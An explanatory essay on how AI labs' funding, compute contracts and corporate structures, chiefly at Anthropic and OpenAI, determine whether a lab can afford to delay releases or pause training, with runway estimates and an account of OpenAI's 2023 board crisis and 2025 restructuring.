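# Financing an AI lab so that it can afford to hold back

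## Where the pressure on a lab to keep going comes from

The best-known AI labs, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are companies that sell access to their current AI models and spend a large part of the money on training the next ones. A lab sometimes has reason to hold back, for example if it judges a finished model too dangerous to sell or doubts that it can control a stronger one. Restraint is any choice by a lab to go slower than it could.

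Holding back costs a lab money, and much of that money belongs to other people. Investors bought shares because they expected growth, cloud companies built data centres because the lab promised to pay for them, and staff took part of their wages in shares. Each group has some way to press the lab to keep going. Whether a lab can stop therefore depends partly on terms it agreed to years earlier, when it was raising money and nobody was thinking about stopping.

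### Shares, loans and boards

A company raises outside money mainly through equity and debt. Equity means selling shares of ownership. The company normally never has to repay shareholders, who gain if it pays out profits or the share price rises, but they can press it through their votes and expectations. Debt is a loan that the company must repay with interest on fixed dates, however the business is doing. Lenders usually have no vote, so their pressure comes from these payment dates. A lender who goes unpaid can sue and eventually push the company into bankruptcy.

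The company law of Delaware, a US state, governs Anthropic. Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise, as charters often do. OpenCasebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* gives the example of Facebook and Google, whose founders got shares with ten votes each while the public got shares with one vote or none. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that a US company files before it lists on a stock exchange, describes non-voting shares, held mostly by business partners, and a single share for the founders' company that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. The people who fund a company can therefore be different from those who hold the votes, and most of the designs for restraint rely on this.

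Preferred shares combine features of debt and equity. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* provisions, their holders can have first claim on dividends and special rights to the assets if the company winds up. The company can also issue shares that it must buy back when the holder asks or when a specified event happens. An investor could in principle ask for a share that the lab must buy back if it stops training for six months. Such a share would act like a loan that comes due during the pause, when repaying it would be hardest. Preferred shares can also carry a board seat. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of Anthropic's preferred shares elected one of its seven directors before the company listed in November 2026.

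The board of directors has legal charge of the company. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, shareholders elect the directors, and a majority of the votes can usually remove any director without giving a reason. An important exception is that if the charter lets a particular class of shares elect its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. The power to stop a lab therefore rests largely with whoever can elect and remove its directors. A nonprofit, trust or founders' company that can do so controls the lab.

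Directors owe a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders. They must inform themselves, act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. US courts ordinarily leave them wide room for judgment, so they don't have to pursue every possible dollar, and a board that held back a product because it might cause harm would have a respectable defence. The duty is stricter when the company is for sale. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. The offer was so far above the valuation by the board's advisers that, he says, the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum.

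### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that loosens this duty. The directors of such a for-profit company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, a director's decision balancing these interests satisfies the duty to shareholders if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A documented decision to delay a dangerous model should easily meet that standard.

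The first decision on how directors of a public benefit corporation must handle a sale gave them more latitude than other directors have. On 29 July 2026, a Delaware judge declined to hold them to the usual rule, which is to seek the best price reasonably available (Cooley, 2026). The judge reasoned that a duty to maximise price is incompatible with a duty to balance several interests. The law firm Weil describes the case law on these directors' duties as scarce, though nearly two dozen public benefit corporations have gone public or plan to.

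The public benefit corporation form allows a board to hold back but does not oblige it to. The people the public benefit is meant to help cannot enforce it, because the directors owe them no duty and only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance it against profit. Listing makes those suits much easier to bring. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 meant about $19 billion worth. In a listed one, $2 million worth is enough. The form also leaves voting rights unchanged, so investors who could not win in court may still be able to elect a different board. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

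### Four kinds of restraint

How costly it becomes depends on what the lab holds back from.

Delaying a release is usually the least expensive way for a lab to hold back. The lab has already paid to train the model, its older models still earn money, and many of the missed sales may simply come later. But it can permanently lose its place in the market. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI ships a stronger chatbot first and analysts then mark Anthropic down as slow and too safe, even if the delay was right. A delay of a few weeks may go unnoticed, but several months would give customers time to switch.

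A lab that keeps a model internal gives up all sales of it, but its staff can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build a successor. Keeping the model internal protects the public from misuse of that model but may do little to slow the lab down, so an investor who cares about the long run might not object.

Stopping one training run wastes the computing already done and delays any product that was to come from it. The loss is limited, because the lab still has the chips and can use them to serve customers or for a different run.

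A pause, in which a lab stops training stronger models altogether, costs the lab money in a different way from a delayed release. The lab saves what it would have spent on research computing only if its suppliers will take the capacity back or it can find another use for it. That spending can be large. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and only $2.4 billion on serving its customers. The lab's models also age during a pause. If rivals keep improving theirs, each month costs the lab more than the last, and it cannot tell its investors when the loss will end. Most of the structures that people have proposed for restraint would survive a delayed release, but a pause would be harder for them to withstand.

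### Five ways money undoes a decision to stop

The most direct way to make a lab resume training is to change its directors. Whoever elects the board can choose directors who will resume it, and the threat alone may be enough. Owners may still be able to bypass directors they cannot easily remove. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee the rights in perpetuity.

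If a lab still needs to raise money, investors can prevent a pause without a vote by declining to fund it. Suppose investors value a lab at $90 billion. It can raise $10 billion by selling new shares that amount to a tenth of the enlarged company. If a pause cuts the valuation to $40 billion, raising the same $10 billion takes a fifth of the company, and the new investors can also ask for board seats or a promise to resume. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests that public benefit status alone could lead some investors to discount the stock, even before the lab has held anything back. The need for money can also change the body that controls a lab. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that it never freely chose its later structure once it needed funds.

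Bills also put pressure on a lab to keep going. The largest come from compute commitments, contracts that oblige a lab to pay for chips, data centres or cloud capacity, often whether or not it uses them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion on such terms, while many of its own customers can leave at little or no notice. The company told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", which would be hard to do during a pause.

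Headline totals for these contracts can mislead because payments fall due only as the supplier delivers capacity. The amount due in the coming year matters more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the payments due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, less than a twelfth of the total. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments carry conditions or termination rights. How much a lab can survive depends on its runway, which is how long it can pay its bills from the money it has and still earns, without raising more.

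Employees can quit, and they have more reason to if a pause lowers the value of their shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way within days. Mass departures weaken the lab, and researchers who join a rival take their knowledge with them, so a pause that drives out most of the staff may not slow the field at all.

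Finally, a supplier can sue over unpaid fees, a lender over a default, and a shareholder over directors neglecting their duty. Even an unsuccessful suit can do harm, because it takes up the directors' time and makes new investors wary. Not all suits push a lab to move faster. For example, Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued over its turn from charity to business, and lost before a federal jury in May 2026.

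These pressures reinforce one another. A falling share price makes it harder to raise money and gives staff a reason to leave. As they leave, the products get worse, revenue drops, and bills that looked manageable become hard to pay. If a structure blocks only one of the five pressures, the lab may still come under the same pressure through the others.

### What to ask of any structure

A lab can have the authority to stop without the money to do so. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model under an agreement with California's attorney general, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. That authority comes with no money, so if the committee used it, OpenAI would lose the sales and its computing bill would stay the same. A lab may also have enough cash for three years but lack secure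 authority to stop, because its investors can quickly replace the board.

Five questions bring out both halves, and they apply to every arrangement from nonprofit control to a cash reserve.

1. **Who can order a stop?** The answer may differ for each kind of restraint. At OpenAI the first decision on whether a model is safe to release belongs to the chief executive or a delegate, and the committee comes in afterwards. At Anthropic the matter is less clear. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such a release. A power to remove directors is also a slower and blunter thing than a power to give the order.

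2. **Who can reverse it?** This covers anyone who can outvote, replace or go around the people who gave the order. It also matters how quickly they can act, and whether they need a reason.

3. **Who pays for it?** Somebody always does. Shareholders may pay through a lower price, staff through the value of their shares, suppliers through contracts that the lab renegotiates or breaks, and donors through money set aside. People who agreed beforehand to bear the loss are less likely to fight it.

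4. **For how long?** Money that covers a three-month delay may be useless for a two-year pause. The runway has to be worked out on the revenue a lab would have while paused, which is probably lower than what it earns now.

5. **Does it still hold if rivals continue?** A pause is unilateral if one lab stops alone and coordinated if its rivals stop too. In a race, a lab that slows down expects rivals to overtake it and to gain lastingly from doing so. Anthropic's own filing points to the difficulty. On the reading of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will not pace its development alone, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to automate AI research. An arrangement can do well on the first four questions and fail here, because every advance by a rival makes the stop dearer and strengthens the case of whoever wants to end it.

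## Working out what a pause would cost

A lab that stops training keeps paying most of its bills. A single division gives a first estimate of how long it can do so:

**Runway in months = (cash + funding that stays available) ÷ (compute commitments + payroll + other running costs − revenue that continues)**

The amounts after the division sign are monthly. Cash includes investments that the lab can sell quickly. Outside funding counts only if the provider must still pay it after the lab pauses. Compute commitments are the minimum payments the contracts require, even if the chips are idle. Payroll includes only cash wages, since giving staff shares uses no cash. Revenue is what customers would still pay for the models the lab already sells.

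Suppose a lab has $12 billion in cash and no outside funding it can rely on. Each month it owes $500 million for computing, $100 million in wages and $100 million in other costs, and it takes in $400 million from customers. It is short by $300 million a month, so its cash will last 40 months. If revenue drops to $200 million, the shortfall rises to $500 million and the cash lasts only 24 months. A lab with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, has no revenue to lose. If a lab's revenue covers all its bills, it can pause for as long as that remains true.

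Dividing a lab's cash by its monthly shortfall works only if the monthly amounts stay level. At the large labs the bills rise, because compute contracts start small and grow as suppliers finish new data centres. It is safer to work year by year, subtracting each year's revenue from its bills and taking the difference out of the cash until none is left.

Runway measures whether the lab can survive a pause, but it leaves out the growth the owners would give up, which can be a much bigger number. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projected Anthropic's revenue for the four quarters after September 2026 at $81.7 billion if growth slows and $193.6 billion if it keeps up the third quarter's pace. If a pause froze sales at the third-quarter level, they would total $68 billion over the same period, so the first year would cost between $14 billion and $126 billion in lost sales. That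 range is too wide to plan with, but even the low end would give shareholders a reason to object.

### What each kind of restraint changes

| Restraint | Compute bills | Revenue | Outside funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | No change | Older models keep selling but lose ground each month | Little change if the delay is short |
| Keeping a model internal | No change | As with a delay, but with no end date | Investors may mark the lab down |
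| Stopping one training run | No change, but the chips are free for other work | Current sales continue, and the next product comes late | Little change |
| Pause | Fall only where the lab can hand capacity back or has not yet signed for it | Current sales continue at first, then decay as rivals improve | Money that depends on growth or new chips may stop |

A lab that stops training can keep selling its current products, and it frees a lot of computing power. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third of it spent on serving customers. Kahn's $9.7 billion figure for research computing alone exceeds this whole bill, so it probably includes other research costs. The freed chips would increase sales only if the lab had more customers to serve.

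Stopping releases, by contrast, saves almost nothing and hurts sales as the lab's models age. The best evidence of how much comes from labs whose new models disappointed. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, helped by the popular GPT-6, then stayed flat for two months at about $50 billion a year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported that insiders largely blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2. The debut can explain only part of the flat spell, because Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) dates the release to 17 November, near the end of it. Anthropic kept growing, but its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz links partly to users liking its models less than its rivals'.

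In both cases growth slowed or stopped, but revenue did not fall. But neither lab had gone a year without a better model while its rivals kept improving, and Anthropic's customers could leave quickly if that happened. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Kahn reports that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service as of June, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A paused lab might also have to cut prices to keep people on ageing models. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

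### Anthropic's numbers

The cost of a pause is easiest to work out for Anthropic, because it had to publish its accounts to list on the stock exchange. The figures below come from its October 2026 registration statement, the November amendments, and the final prospectus, which a company issues once it has set the share price.

**Anthropic's cash comes to about $248 billion.** It had about $131 billion at the end of June, according to its October filing. In November it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion worth (Anthropic, 2026), and a private sale to suppliers raised another $26 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reads the final prospectus as leaving the company about $117 billion of this after fees and the portion that went to existing shareholders. The total uses the June figure because a newer one, $146.6 billion at the end of September, includes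 a credit line, which a lender may be able to refuse to a company that has stopped growing.

**Compute bills are $71 billion in the first year, then about $117 billion a year.** Anthropic has $900.9 billion of commitments, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the first year, to September 2027. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of that total falls due before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's bill leaves $380.9 billion for the following 39 months, or $9.8 billion a month.

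**Payroll and other running costs are an estimated $18 billion a year.** Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an adjusted profit margin of 15% before share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Its other costs were therefore about $14.4 billion. Compute was $9.9 billion of that, leaving roughly $4.5 billion a quarter for everything else.

**Revenue is $68 billion a year**, based on multiplying the third quarter's revenue by four. This is a little low because the company is still growing. *Anthropic*, a profile by the data vendor Sacra, estimates that sales were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October.

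### Three cases

All three cases assume that Anthropic pays every commitment in full, earns nothing from idle chips and raises no new money. The first month in each is October 2026, although the offering closed in November.

In the first case, **sales hold** at $68 billion a year. First-year bills total $89 billion, of which $71 billion is for compute. Bills exceed sales by $21 billion, so cash falls from $248 billion to $227 billion. From the second year, bills rise to $135 billion a year, which is $67 billion more than sales.

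In the second case, **sales fall by half over a year** and then stay at that level. Revenue falls from an annual rate of $68 billion to $34 billion, so the lab collects about $51 billion that year. The gap is $38 billion in the first year and $101 billion a year after that.

In the third case, Anthropic **can't raise new funding**. It announces the pause in October, before it has sold any shares, and investors withdraw from the offering. Anthropic starts the pause with $131 billion, and its sales fall by half as before.

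| $ billion | Sales hold | Sales halve | Sales halve, no offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 248 | 248 | 131 |
| First-year gap | 89 − 68 = 21 | 89 − 51 = 38 | 89 − 51 = 38 |
| Left after one year | 227 | 210 | 93 |
| Yearly gap after that | 135 − 68 = 67 | 135 − 34 = 101 | 135 − 34 = 101 |
| Left after two years | 160 | 109 | Runs out after about 23 months |
| Left after three years | 93 | 8 | – |
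| Left after four years | 26 | Runs out after about 37 months | – |

If sales hold, the lab reaches the end of 2030 with about $9 billion. Its position after that depends on how quickly its payments fall. The remaining $449 billion of commitments runs to 2045, an average of $30 billion a year, but the payments are probably much larger in the early years.

The $248 billion would cover the gap for a little over four years, because larger contracts start in the second year. Simply dividing it by the first-year gap of $21 billion would have given a badly wrong answer of almost twelve years.

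In the two cases where sales halve, the November offering funds about 14 more months of a pause. A lab that expects it may need to stop should raise money before it discloses this, although investors who bought without knowing of the plan might sue.

Changing some of the inputs could change the results substantially. If revenue held at Sacra's $80 billion instead of $68 billion, the lab would have about $51 billion more by the end of 2030. Each 1% of interest on the cash would bring in about $2.5 billion in the first year. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the stated total. If half of that came due before 2031, the lab in the first case would run out of money about a year earlier. Payroll could also rise, because employees might want cash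 instead of shares if the share price fell. By subtraction, Anthropic gave staff roughly $1.1 billion in share-based pay in the third quarter.

Even without a pause, Anthropic needs about $135 billion a year from late 2027 to cover its bills, which is twice its third-quarter rate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That is a sensible precaution against weak demand, but the company still grows in that scenario, and a pause could easily turn out worse.

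### Funding that depends on building more

None of the three cases includes the money Anthropic's suppliers have promised it. The promises are large, but most come with conditions that a paused lab would struggle to meet.

In March 2026 Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion on request until the end of 2030. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that access depends on conditions in other compute contracts and on revenue targets for the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the money. Anthropic has beaten every target so far, but it was growing very fast at the time.

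A twelve-month target is slow to reflect a fall in sales, which could help a lab that pauses. In the case where sales halve, Anthropic still collects $51 billion over the first year. That is more than it earned in the year to September 2026, because sales were much smaller at the start of that year. A lab might therefore still be able to meet a fixed target while its sales were collapsing. If the target rose every year, the lab would miss it much sooner.

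Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion, paid in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. AMD, a chipmaker, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips. A lab that stopped taking new capacity would no longer reach these milestones, so the funding would end just as the lab began to need it. The lab could keep taking capacity to get the money, but it would then have to pay for that capacity.

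The largest amount is a potential loan of up to $42 billion from Broadcom, which leases computing equipment to Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic could use the money only to pay rent on that equipment. The loan would postpone some bills, but Anthropic would still have to repay it, and a pause would reduce the revenue available to do so.

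Part of this conditional money has already become cash. In the November private sale, Google bought about $10 billion of shares and AMD bought $2.5 billion. Both purchases counted towards existing commitments, so Google's remaining commitment fell from $20 billion to $10 billion and AMD's from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. The total has not changed, but Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to use that $12.5 billion, which is good for a lab that might pause.

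Google, Amazon and AMD still have $27.5 billion to give. If all of it arrived during a pause in which sales had halved, it would pay for a little over three months. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that a shortage of financing is unlikely to limit the growth of AI computing soon. That may well be right for a lab that is expanding, but it offers little reassurance to one that has paused, since the same suppliers would then be financing unused chips.

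### Reselling, deferring and cancelling

The cases also assume that Anthropic cannot get out of any contract, which is nearly true for its three big cloud suppliers. Its minimum payments to Microsoft and Google run until 2033, and those to Amazon until 2036. It can end those agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that cover capacity Microsoft never delivered. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference.

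The contracts with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are much easier to leave. They cover up to $120.5 billion of computing into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expects these to be the first contracts Anthropic would drop.

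It is harder to say how much this would take off the $71 billion first-year bill. Four months of SpaceXAI capacity, from June to September 2027, would cost $12.4 billion, but Anthropic lists only about $4.3 billion of its first-year commitments as conditional or open to termination, so that amount can't include all four months. Either the first-year bill leaves them out, and cancelling saves nothing in the table above, or it includes them as firm commitments, and cancelling saves about $12 billion.

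Nearly all of the $213.8 billion in the same category falls due after September 2027. Many of the conditions protect Anthropic only if a supplier fails. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. Anthropic could not use a clause like that because it had decided to stop training.

A pause might still trigger some of these clauses indirectly. Many of the smaller suppliers borrow to build, and lenders look at who will rent the finished data centre. If the main tenant announced a pause, some lenders might pull out, the supplier would miss its deadline and the commitment would lapse. If $100 billion of the bills due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 lapsed this way, the runway with sales halved would grow from about 37 months to 48.

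Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying rent during a pause, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders, so it would have good reason to press Anthropic not to pause.

A lab can defer buying chips if it has planned to. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic reserves data centre space early and orders the chips later, once it knows how many it needs. If it paused between the two steps, it would be paying for the space but not for the chips.

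The remaining option is to resell the computing. SpaceX has its own AI models and still rents computing to Anthropic, a competitor. It is less clear whether Anthropic could resell capacity it rents from Google or Amazon, because those companies sell computing themselves and may not want a customer undercutting them. In a unilateral pause, the buyers most likely to want that many AI chips are also rival labs, so the paused lab would be paying its bills by helping them go faster. Softer contract terms, agreed in advance, would be a better solution.

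### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI has not listed and publishes no comparable accounts, so most of its figures come from press reports based on unnamed sources.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | About $248 billion, counting the offering | Not published |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
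| Compute commitments to the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | About $750 billion |

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. Huxiu reports that OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion but does not make clear how much of that it could cancel.

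Nobody outside OpenAI can work out its runway without knowing its cash balance, but they can work out how long new money would last. OpenAI is forecast to use $3.3 billion of cash a month in 2027. At that rate, the $11 billion it had raised by early November would last a little over three months, and the full $20 billion would last six. These figures assume no pause. If a pause made annual sales fall from $50 billion to $25 billion over a year, OpenAI would collect about $12.5 billion less than if sales had stayed flat. If its costs did not change, its cash use would rise to at least $52 billion a year, and $20 billion would last less than five months.

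OpenAI is also preparing to go public in the first half of 2027. Until then, it depends on persuading investors to put in more money every few months, and a pause would be hard to explain to them. Anthropic was in a stronger position even before its offering, because its revenue nearly covered its costs.

### What the filings leave out

In a registration statement, a company warns investors about risks to its business, but it does not have to estimate what a pause would cost. An outsider has to work out that figure from incomplete information.

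The most important figure is how much Anthropic must pay whatever happens. Zinner points out that adding up the contracts does not give this figure, because some amounts are minimums, some cover agreements that either side can cancel, and others depend on what suppliers deliver. A lab could clear this up by publishing a month-by-month schedule of the payments it cannot avoid.

Revenue is uncertain too. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy, but it does not split the figure by quarter. A lab with revenue of $68 billion a year would lose $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion of it by cutting off customers who supplied that share. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the third-quarter accounts are also unaudited.

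The hardest number to find is how quickly customers would leave. It can't be worked out from past accounts, because Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout the period they cover. Runway would be more than a year shorter if sales halved than if they held steady, so a lab that wants to know whether it can afford to stop should study which of its customers stayed the last time a rival had the better model.

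## Putting a nonprofit in control

If directors stop a lab against its shareholders' wishes, the shareholders may soon replace them. One way to prevent this is to have a nonprofit choose the directors instead. OpenAI has used versions of this arrangement since 2019.

The charity is a nonprofit corporation, so it has no shareholders and may not pay out profits. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and they owe their duty to the charity's stated mission. If they neglect that mission, the state's attorney general can take them to court on the public's behalf.

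A nonprofit can't sell shares, so it can't raise money from investors directly. It can set up a company and let investors buy shares in that, while keeping the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The investors have a claim on the profits, but the nonprofit decides who runs the business. It doesn't need to own much of the company to do this. If the company's charter gives the nonprofit a special class of shares that elects the board, it could sell all its other shares and stay in control.

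Charities control some very large companies, but usually because they want the profits. The owner of the chocolate maker Hershey funds a school and the owner of the drug maker Novo Nordisk funds medical research, so both want much the same thing as other shareholders. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) identifies only three companies that combined outside investors with self-appointed overseers whose mission conflicted sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

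### Donations, then capped returns

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations funded it at first, but its directors soon concluded that these would never cover the cost of their plans. In 2019 they moved the business and its staff into a new for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary, and investors were warned in writing that the mission came before profit.

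The subsidiary also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so an investment of $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any profit above the cap went to the nonprofit.

The cap changes who bears the cost of a pause. The table shows what happens to that $10 million investor if a pause cuts their share of the profits by a fifth.

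| Investor's share before the cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives | Investor's loss from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | $60 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $200 million |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | Nothing |

In the last row the nonprofit absorbs the whole loss, and its share falls from $500 million to $200 million. The investor's only financial reason to object would be the longer wait. But this happens only after the investment has returned more than 100 times its cost, which very few investments do. Below the cap, an investor loses as much from a pause as an ordinary shareholder would.

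The nonprofit had a similar interest, since it would have become rich only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, cites 2023 reports that, apart from its right to profits above the caps, the nonprofit held only about 2% of the equity.

Investors came to dislike the caps. The Japanese investment company SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped subsidiary with an ordinary for-profit company, and this appears to be part of why OpenAI dropped the caps in 2025. Because OpenAI needed the money, investors could get this change without outvoting the nonprofit.

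### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. It had the legal right to do this because it controlled the subsidiary completely and its directors had no duty to protect the investors' money. Five days later it made Altman chief executive again, and all but one of the directors who had removed him agreed to leave the board.

The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter think that worries about safety and the speed of commercial releases contributed to his firing, though they acknowledge that the directors may simply have disliked him.

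The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft gave them the most direct hold over the board. By 20 November, 700 of them had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return. If they had all left, only about 70 employees would have remained. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen as interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped remove Altman and now publicly regretted it.

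Many of these employees were about to become rich from a sale OpenAI had arranged, in which investors would buy some of the staff's shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The crisis put that sale in doubt. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares within weeks had an obvious reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of the board's argument. Thrive Capital, the fund leading the purchase, also led the investors' campaign to reinstate him.

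Microsoft made the threat to leave believable. It had learned of the dismissal only moments before it happened, and two days later it announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, together with colleagues. This meant that 700 people could move together and carry on with much the same work. If they had needed to find new jobs separately, many would probably have stayed.

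OpenAI also trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud, and much of Microsoft's promised investment was to come as computing on that cloud instead of cash. The new team would have had chips from the start. If the board had fallen out with Microsoft, it would have struggled to find enough chips elsewhere.

During the negotiations, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That may have been legally correct, but it gave the staff no reason to stay. The investors and employees won without a shareholder vote or a court order, so more legal authority would not have saved the board.

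The episode is only indirect evidence about how staff would react to a pause. The board removed a popular chief executive and gave the public little explanation, whereas a board that stopped training after a documented accident might keep more of its staff. But a long pause could hurt the value of employees' shares just as badly, and rivals would still be hiring.

### What the two states obtained

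In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares but have no control. It needed the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates and holds its assets. Both objected to the loss of control, and OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025.

The restructuring, which OpenAI calls a recapitalization, took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the company. Microsoft had 27%, and other investors and staff had 47%. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms, and the commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*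 (2025) closely match them.

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | The Foundation alone |
| Remove them | The Foundation, or holders of two-thirds of the other shares, who can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months |
| Halt the release of a model | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, among others |
| Change the company's mission or sell control of it | The company, with the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California |
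| Create new shares that vote on directors | The company, in most cases only with the Foundation's written approval |
| Give up the Class N shares | The Foundation's board |

Fried and Reiter doubt that the other shareholders' power to remove directors matters much. The Foundation can immediately replace a removed director with another person of its choice. If votes matched the October 2025 shareholdings, removing a director would also require Microsoft's support, because Microsoft held more than a third of the shares outside the Foundation.

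On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This goes well beyond the ordinary balancing rule for a public benefit corporation. Under the company's charter, directors are also not liable for following this rule. A shareholder who sued over a release halted for safety would therefore have a very weak case. The ordinary balancing rule still applies to other matters, such as lobbying.

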